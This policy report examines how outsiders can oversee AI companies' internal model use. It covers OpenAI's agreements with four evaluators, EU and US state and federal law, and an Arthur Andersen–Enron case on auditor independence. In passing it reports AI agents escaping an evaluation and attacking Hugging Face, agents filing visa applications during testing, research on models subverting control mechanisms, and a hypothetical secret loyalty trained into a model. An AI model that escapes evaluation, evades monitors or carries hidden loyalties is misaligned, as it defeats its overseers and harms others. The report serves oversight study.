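### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it would give them "deep access" to internal models and systems. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge it had signed in September. Each engagement starts from an agreed scope, and the four engagements differ a lot.

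Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will check whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

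METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did, and it sets its own priorities within the run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed something broader. According to thezvi, METR also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.

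Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems fair, because helping a company fix its models is useful but isn't an audit.

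Apollo's terms are the clearest example of the restrictions. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact material merely because it is unfavourable.

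Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can listen but can't publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

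Some of this is defensible, since employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have rumours about it published as findings. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because an engineer who suspects a senior executive would probably not approach an evaluator who then has to tell the company.

### Has OpenAI kept its pledge?

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that OpenAI's four outside assessors have very narrow access and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

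OpenAI had by then dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to walk back quietly, and the other two agree. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had promised them much more. The three are in dispute with their former employer, but they worked closely with the outside investigators and knew what those investigators lacked.

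OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

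Apollo, like OpenAI, has favoured this narrow scope. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described outside assessment as a way to confirm particular safety claims or add evidence about them. Apollo's principles from September 2026 recommend that evaluators organise their work around the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. An evaluator with four months and six people has to choose what to study, and a specific claim is easier to test than a general promise to be safe.

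Still, the critics are right about the pledge. An employee doesn't normally need permission to speak to each colleague, and Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a competitor could offer far more. OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise by late November 2026, though it could still do so in a later phase, and the four research projects it has announced are useful.

### How close any of this comes to a central auditor

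The table compares the terms of the main arrangements. METR appears in four of them because companies keep choosing it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who picks interviewees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | METR; companies supply access and tokens | Best internal models with raw reasoning; information on internal use and monitoring | Unclear | METR writes the report; companies can redact their own non-public facts or leave silently |
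| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitors, July–August 2026 | METR takes no fee; Redwood unclear | Internal code and documents | Unclear; access to some technical staff | Public summary only; OpenAI can redact, and evaluators can't independently disclose the redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access announced; more limited than METR's in October | Unclear | More limited rights than METR's in October |
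| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Internal tools on a par with risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Staff can share information as with a colleague | METR; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Apollo; OpenAI can redact, and staff remarks need its confirmation or independent proof |
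| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Unclear; interviews not among the listed access | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models; alignment tests and their results | OpenAI | Transluce, but no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Model internals and training runs | Unclear | Goodfire publishes some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

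METR's four-company pilot comes closest to a central auditor in breadth, but it covered only one month, and METR saw internal use mostly through the companies' own descriptions. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. If it keeps the same terms, companies would again be free to leave without explanation.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the depth of access a central auditor would have. It appears to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR can follow leads across much of the company, but it lacks the authority to examine anything it likes, and nothing announced so far would let it rule out deliberate concealment by Anthropic's leaders. Accenture could eventually see as much, but its commercial ties would make its conclusions harder to trust.

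The agreements at OpenAI are further away. Apollo's and METR's resemble AAL-2 in places, since both organisations can inspect training records, but only within limits OpenAI has agreed to. Transluce reviews one set of tests, and Goodfire mostly helps OpenAI's staff. thezvi notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Because OpenAI has divided the work among them, all four might miss a pattern that spans their assignments.

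METR could still become something like a central auditor without anyone deciding that it should. It now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and it has held non-public information from Google and Meta. If more companies adopted Anthropic's terms and chose METR, it would know more about internal use across the industry than any government agency that relied on public reports.

METR would know this only for as long as the companies agreed to give it access. Nothing in these arrangements legally obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to do so, and a chief executive with a plot to hide could narrow the next agreement or decline to sign one. That would attract criticism, and perhaps suspicion, but METR could not force the company to restore its access.

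## What may governments see of internal AI use by law?

No government body continuously monitors everything AI companies do with their own models. The European Union's AI Office comes closest, because it can demand documents and access to a model, and seek fines if a company refuses. California gets more regular information about internal use, but only in summaries that the companies write. The US federal government mostly relies on what companies choose to share.

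The table covers the laws and voluntary arrangements in place in late 2026. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Instrument | Reaches internal use? | Who receives the information | Confidentiality | Can the recipient compel more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably in many cases, but untested | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Legal duty to protect trade secrets and source code | Yes: documents, access to models, fines |
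| California's SB 53 | Yes, by name | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests; other officials may receive it | No independent means of verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, by name | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential; other public bodies may receive it | No independent means of verification |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Only for models heading towards release | Federal agencies, including the National Security Agency | Nondisclosure and security terms | No |
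| White House Accord | Partly, through monitoring of training and deployment | A committee of the company's own board | No duty to report to the government | No |
| CAISI and UK AI Security Institute agreements | Mainly the models, and much less what staff do with them | The institute | Terms agreed with each company | No |

### The European Union can demand access

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request the documents a company must already keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the company complies. If that information isn't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The office can bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that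 refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is less clear whether these powers apply to internal use. The Act covers AI systems that a company "puts into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use". Kwon and Casper think this covers internal deployment within the EU. They also think the research exemption protects systems built solely for scientific research, but not an AI agent that speeds up the development of commercial models.

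The Act attaches duties to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can rarely do much with a model until someone connects it to tools and infrastructure, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside a company.

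But the same recital makes an exception for a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its internal research agent qualifies. The AI Office could reply that the company's next product depends on the agent's work. Location may matter too, since a model that only staff in San Francisco use might never enter service in the EU.

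The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further in some respects. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and must reassess a model after certain changes, such as giving it new tools. But they must send the AI Office a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. The company also judges whether a change is big enough to require an update, so it could make many small changes to an internal model and treat each as too small to require one.

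Signatories must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues say this can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they think it could range from querying a model to inspecting it fully. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, adds that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The office can still demand access, but it has to know what to ask for.

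### State laws that mention internal use

California and New York avoid some of the EU's ambiguity by regulating internal use explicitly. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, enacted that December, have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" internally. They must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments every three months, although California lets a company set another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing.

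These summaries are the closest thing any government has to a regular report on internal use. But Kwon and Casper point out that the states get neither the test data nor the raw incident logs and have no technical means of checking what a company tells them. Neither act defines "extensively", so it isn't clear how much a company can use a new model internally before the duty to review applies.

An internal model can also change a lot in three months. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more than the assessed version could, even though no single change met the company's own test for disclosure. The next summary might describe the result, but the state would have learned nothing while the changes were happening.

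Both states also require companies to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents had escaped from an evaluation. If an attack by hundreds of agents on another company falls outside the definition, a secret loyalty that has not yet harmed anyone probably would too.

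Both states' confidentiality rules still let officials share the information within government. California's attorney general or emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may also share reports with other public bodies. Sharing makes it harder for one official to suppress a warning, but it also gives more people the chance to leak it.

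New York adds a useful requirement that large developers register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew the registration every two years. The state will therefore know which companies it oversees, while California has to work that out for itself. Registration doesn't reveal what models those companies run internally, and the act covers only models with some connection to New York.

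Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. An auditor could test some of the claims the other two states have to take on trust. Two more California acts from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the private organisations that check AI. They affect who might audit a company more than what the state can see.

### Two designs in Congress

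A federal law could replace much of this. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no step after its referral to two committees that day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The office of Lori Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, says the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the bill passes, those states could lose the reports they have just begun to receive.

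The bill applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Duties increase with the size of the company. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which is critical of the bill, describes the upper tiers. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year that they follow it. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organisation".

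The verifier's job is harder than the auditor's, because a company might follow its safety framework perfectly and still be unsafe if the framework is weak. The verifier would judge whether following the framework keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when staff use the model inside the company. This would be the first federal check on internal use, though the verifier would need much less information than a full set of usage logs.

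Private verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce would do the assessing. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this model, likes that verifiers would compete and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. But it wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs House work on AI, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks outside audits alone are not enough. His approach is closer to a central auditor because a public agency would do the reviewing. Amuse on X cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists are backing parts of the FRONTIER Act. A company has an interest in who inspects it, but OpenAI's support would not make the bill a bad one.

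Another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would give the government much deeper access by letting the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that this design is circular. The department needs to know that a company has a covered model before it can ask for the records, but for a purely internal model those records may be the only evidence that it exists. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A company could therefore break the disclosure rule for years without the ban affecting its internal model.

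### What the White House gets by asking

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, creates a voluntary route for the government to see models early. The director of the National Security Agency decides, based on classified tests, which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to require a licence or permit for new models.

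This lets the government see a model shortly before others get it. The government can learn what the model can do, but not what employees have done with it over the previous six months. It may never see a model the company doesn't intend to release, because the 30 days count back from a planned release. RUSI also objects to the classified threshold because outsiders can't see the criteria, whereas the EU's powers rest on published law.

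Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company suspended access for every customer because complying selectively would have been difficult. RUSI takes this as a reminder that a government can command what companies now offer voluntarily. Export control law let the government decide who inside Anthropic could use a model, but the directive did not give it a log of that use.

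The White House Accord of 29 September leaves oversight mostly to the companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, under which the auditors report to the board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

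After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim for their board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the companies will choose the auditors, and nothing in the Accord entitles the government to read the auditors' reports.

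Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for putting these promises into practice. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force in October. The task force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* says the task force is considering mandatory incident reports.

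Clayton's example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. Mandatory reports would help with accidents like this, because the company usually wants to fix the problem and other people may notice it anyway. The reports would help less with a deliberate plot, since the people required to report it might be the ones carrying it out.

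### The testing institutes

The US and British governments each have a technical body that tests frontier models. The American one began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He told it to develop voluntary standards and focus on national security risks, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. RUSI sees both changes as part of a wider move from "safety" towards "security".

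The institutes have expertise that most regulators lack, but neither has a legal power to enter a company and inspect its usage logs, so they depend on the companies' consent. Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluation that short may find some dangerous capabilities, but it shows little about how a company has used the model.

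The narrower American mandate also limits what the government can learn. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't show whether a chief executive has exclusive use of it or whether it has a hidden loyalty. CAISI could learn to look for both, but it would need more than early access to a finished model.

### How a secret training stage could escape notice

Suppose a chief executive in San Francisco has a secret loyalty trained into a research model that the company will never release. California would receive its next quarterly summary as usual, perhaps from employees who know nothing about the extra training. If the executive ordered them to leave the training out of the summary, SB 53 would allow a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to deter someone trying to take over a country.

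The EU's AI Office could demand the training records if it had grounds and the Act applied to that model, but it would first need to learn that there was something to look for. CAISI might eventually test a public model that the internal one had helped to train, but it would probably be looking for cyber and weapons capabilities. An auditor hired under the Accord could find the extra stage if its contract gave it access to training records, and would then report it to the board.

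The earliest warning would therefore probably have to come from an employee. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, but it protects only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an odd training job might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Kwon and Casper add that even protected employees must recognise the problem, understand why a regulator would care about it, and accept the risk to their careers.

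## How did Arthur Andersen lose its independence from the companies it audited?

The outside auditors that AI companies hire under the White House Accord will report to a committee of each company's board. Arthur Andersen worked under much the same arrangement at Enron, an energy trading company in Houston. Andersen was one of the "Big Five" accounting firms, with about 85,000 staff worldwide, according to Rochester Business Journal's *Collateral damage* (2005). It had audited Enron for 16 years when Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and about a year later Andersen had almost ceased to exist.

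Two investigations supply most of the evidence about Enron. The company's board commissioned the first, and its *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) blamed Enron's managers, its directors and Andersen. Andrews (2002), in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, replied for the firm that this was a self-review meant to protect Enron's leaders by shifting the blame. The objection had some merit because Winokur had been an Enron director since 1985, although he left the judgement of the board to Powers and Troubh. It is harder to make against the second investigation, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron’s Collapse* (2002). The subcommittee's staff had subpoenas and more than a million pages of documents, and they criticised the board severely as well as Andersen.

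### What Andersen knew

Enron owned shares in other companies, and a fall in their price would have reduced its reported profits. A company can normally pay an outsider to bear such a loss. Enron instead set up separate entities, several of them called Raptors, which promised to cover the losses but whose main asset was Enron's own stock. If an investment lost $100 million, a Raptor would owe Enron $100 million, and Enron could record a gain that cancelled the loss. But no outsider had taken on the risk, and if Enron's share price fell too, the Raptor couldn't pay.

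Accounting rules let a company treat a special-purpose entity as independent only if an outside owner controlled it and kept at risk an investment worth at least 3 per cent of its assets. For the entities known as the Raptors, that money came from a partnership run by Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer. He made at least $30 million from his partnerships' dealings with Enron. Powers and his colleagues concluded that Enron's transactions with the Raptors had inflated its earnings by almost $1 billion in little over a year, in late 2000 and 2001.

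Andersen's auditors had seen much of this. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, gave the board's audit committee a page that rated several of the company's accounting practices as high risk. On his own copy he wrote, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits." Andersen recommended no changes, and no director asked for any. The firm put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in both 1999 and 2000.

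Fourteen senior Andersen partners met on 5 February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, as well as trading profits that an email about the meeting called "intelligent gambling", and decided to keep Enron. A week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed Enron's disclosures about these dealings and would issue an unqualified opinion, meaning that it had no reservations about the accounts. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody told the committee about the partners' concerns.

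An Andersen spokesman said that Enron had withheld critical information about Chewco, another of the partnerships, and a memo that surfaced in early 2002 gave this claim some support. But the memo concerned only one of many suspect transactions on which Andersen had advised (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

### Fees and self-review

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, or roughly $1 million a week. Fees for the other work had first exceeded the audit fees in 1999. Fox News reported that Andersen's partners estimated at their February meeting that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. At a Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired Enron's audit committee, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said no, and that an auditor who admitted it "would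 not last very long".

Andersen also had to decide whether Enron had properly accounted for structures that Andersen itself had helped to design. It charged Enron $5.7 million for work on the Chewco and Fastow partnerships, separately from the normal audit fee, and about $1.3 million of its bills concerned the Raptors. An auditor who rejected Enron's accounting for the Raptors would have been telling colleagues that they had sold the client bad advice, which would be awkward even if no future fees depended on it.

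Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, which called the combination of internal and external auditing an "integrated audit". Most directors found Andersen's day-to-day involvement useful. One director, Lord Wakeham, told Senate staff he had been concerned that the firm might be too close to management. Andersen's people worked full-time in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from the firm. These ties make it harder for auditors to accuse someone of breaking the rules, but investigators found much less direct evidence about their effect at Enron than about the effect of fees.

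Andersen could still overrule Enron. In September 2001 it decided that its earlier advice on the Raptors had broken accounting rules and made Enron reverse the entries, which cut Enron's reported equity by $1.2 billion. Enron announced the cut in October and was bankrupt by early December.

### How Enron got a critic removed

Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions, was a safeguard against auditors who grew too close to a client. Carl Bass, a partner in the group, had been objecting to Enron's methods since 1999. In February 2000 he wrote that he was "still bothered" by one of Enron's partnerships, which he thought had no real substance, according to CNN/Money (2002). He also questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster.

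Enron's managers complained to Duncan about Bass, as Duncan's lawyer confirmed in the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. An Andersen executive's handwritten note, quoted in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, reads "Client sees need to replace Carl". Andersen then took Bass off Enron matters. CNN/Money, citing the Wall Street Journal, dates his removal to 2000, but the Los Angeles Times gives 2001, and the Senate investigators put it in March 2001, shortly after Andersen's chief executive had visited Enron. The directors whom the investigators interviewed said that nobody had told them about it.

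The group's advice was valuable because Bass's job did not depend on keeping Enron happy. But the audit team could disregard him, and federal prosecutors later alleged that the team had gone directly against accounting methods his group had approved. Enron could also get him moved without even threatening to dismiss Andersen, because Duncan, who managed the relationship, passed the complaint on inside the firm.

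The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005) names Bass, usually described as an ignored whistleblower, as one of the seven. This was a complaint, not a finding, and it doesn't change what his emails show about what Andersen knew.

### The earlier case at Waste Management

Andersen had already got into serious trouble over Waste Management, a rubbish disposal company near Chicago. *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Andersen settled without admitting or denying the findings.

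Staff movement is much better documented in this case. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer the company had employed since going public had previously been an auditor at Andersen. About 14 former Andersen employees worked there during the 1990s, mostly in important financial posts. Andersen's auditors were therefore often negotiating with former auditors from their own firm.

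In 1991 Andersen put Robert Allgyer in charge of its Waste Management audit, partly for his "devotion to client service". He was also marketing director of the Chicago office, and his duties there included selling other services to audit clients. Soon afterwards Waste Management capped the fee for the audit at its headquarters but let Andersen earn more from "special work". Over seven years, the headquarters paid Andersen $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other work. It paid about another $6 million to Andersen Consulting, a related business that later broke away and became Accenture, now an evaluator at Anthropic. Andersen based Allgyer's pay partly on the firm's total billings to Waste Management.

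By February 1994 the auditors had found errors of $128 million, enough to reduce Waste Management's 1993 net income before special items by 12 per cent. The company refused to correct them. Allgyer consulted senior colleagues, including the firm's managing partner, and they approved a clean audit report anyway. They reasoned that most of the errors belonged to earlier years, so the effect on 1993 alone was too small to matter.

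Andersen then negotiated a plan under which Waste Management would write off the accumulated errors, typically over five to seven years, and change some of its methods. A year later the auditors counted $163 million of errors, and the partners asked one another whether the client had "taken the pill" yet. Waste Management corrected its accounts in February 1998, admitting that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion. It was the largest such correction in the SEC's history at that time.

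Andersen paid the SEC $7 million in June 2001, the largest civil penalty ever imposed on a Big Five firm, and became the first of the five to consent to a fraud injunction, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen makes $7m payout to SEC* (2001). Enron had paid Andersen about that much every seven weeks in 2000. In CNN/Money's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001), the head of Andersen's North American business called the settlement a "business decision" and said the allegations were limited to one client.

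The settlement came too late to prevent the Raptors, because Andersen had already approved Enron's accounts for 2000. Waste Management, though, had corrected its accounts 16 months before Enron's first deal with a Fastow partnership. By then Andersen's leaders had good reason to stop approving accounts that worried their own experts, but they approved such accounts again at Enron.

### The shredding and the collapse

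The SEC began investigating Enron on 17 October 2001. Andersen's policy was to keep the papers that supported an audit and discard drafts and personal notes. Dorsey Baskin, a senior Andersen partner, told Congress that staff should also have kept the notes once a lawsuit was filed or threatened. But he testified that Duncan organised the destruction of thousands of documents shortly after 23 October (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

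Another partner had urged 89 employees at a meeting, ten of them from the Enron team, to follow the policy. He said that if they destroyed documents in the normal way and someone sued the next day, "that's great", because whatever might have interested somebody was "gone and irretrievable". CCBJ, a journal for company lawyers, quotes these remarks from the Supreme Court's opinion.

Prosecutors tried to negotiate a guilty plea with the firm, and when the talks broke down they charged it with a single count of obstructing justice, according to *Andersen’s Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003). The charge concerned the documents rather than the quality of the audits. It became public on 14 March 2002, and clients began to leave. By early April, Andersen had called off talks about merging its foreign partnerships with those of its rival KPMG. A jury convicted the firm in June. The New York Times reported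 that the firm's American workforce fell from 28,000 to about 200.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in May 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade somebody to withhold or alter documents needed in an official proceeding. According to *Significant Meaninglessness*, an article from the Cato Institute, the trial judge had told jurors that an intent to "impede" the proceeding's fact-finding was enough. The justices held that these instructions did not properly explain the offence, because jurors could have convicted Andersen without finding that anyone there knew they were doing wrong. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* adds that prosecutors had to show that the person doing the persuading had a particular proceeding in mind.

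The distinction matters because companies routinely delete old files, and some do it partly so that nobody can demand them later. The Court didn't decide whether Andersen's staff had acted with criminal intent, and it had no reason to judge their audits. The ruling could restore part of the firm's reputation but not its business, because the clients had left before the verdict.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

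Before Enron, accounting firms largely checked one another. Deloitte & Touche peer-reviewed Andersen in late 2001 and looked especially closely at its Houston office, but did not review Andersen's work for Enron.

Congress replaced much of this system with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private body overseen by the SEC (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The PCAOB inspects the auditors of listed companies, writes the standards they must follow and can punish them. Listed companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, so an accounting firm can't cut the board's budget by taking its business elsewhere.

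Other parts of the act dealt with most of the ways Andersen had become dependent on its clients. An audit firm may no longer keep an audit client's books, do its internal auditing or design its financial computer systems. It may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees. The committee's independent directors, not the company's managers, must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand over to others after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or a top financial officer, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. The act also made it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started yet.

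These rules would have stopped Andersen from auditing much of its own work at Enron. They seem less likely to protect someone like Bass, because a firm can still move an inconvenient expert to other clients. The act requires a second partner to review each audit, but Andersen had such a reviewer at Waste Management, and he agreed with Allgyer. A one-year wait would also have done little to change hiring at a company that had taken its finance chiefs from its auditor for a quarter of a century.

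The accounting industry tried to influence its new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), before it opened. In October 2002 the SEC reportedly rejected John Biggs, a pension fund director, as the board's first head amid opposition from the industry and from Republicans, according to CBS News' *Wall Street Watchdogs Get An 'F'*. Years later, PCAOB staff leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG.

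### Do consulting fees corrupt audits?

People usually conclude from Enron that Andersen went easy on the company to protect its consulting income. The Congressional Research Service (2002) still treated this as an open question that July, and two studies from the same year seem at first to support opposite answers.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used fee figures that US companies had just begun to publish. They looked for signs that managers had adjusted their companies' profits, mainly through accruals, the entries that make a year's profit differ from the cash that came in. For example, if customers owe a company $100 million, it has to estimate how much they will never pay. Estimating $2 million instead of $5 million raises its profit by $3 million without bringing in any extra cash. The researchers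 estimated each company's normal accruals from factors such as its sales and equipment, and treated the rest as discretionary.

Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers have nudged the figures. Companies that paid higher audit fees had smaller discretionary accruals and were less likely to meet or beat forecasts so narrowly.

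DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined whether auditors of companies in financial distress had issued going-concern opinions, which are public warnings that a company might not survive the next year. Managers hate these warnings, so an auditor protecting its fees ought to issue fewer of them. The researchers found no link between going-concern opinions and either non-audit or audit fees. They suggested that auditors have more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they can gain by pleasing a client.

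Both results could be right. The first study measured the client's figures, where an auditor can let many small judgements through unnoticed. The second measured whether auditors issued a warning about distressed companies, whose failure would soon expose a missing one. Enron's accounts for 2000 were a problem of the first kind. The company reported a profit of $979 million that year, so it would not have been in a sample of distressed firms.

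But the first study doesn't show that the fees caused the accruals. A company that is growing fast or making complicated deals may buy more advice and also have unusual accruals, even if its auditor is honest. When Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis with a measure that adjusted for each company's performance, the link largely disappeared.

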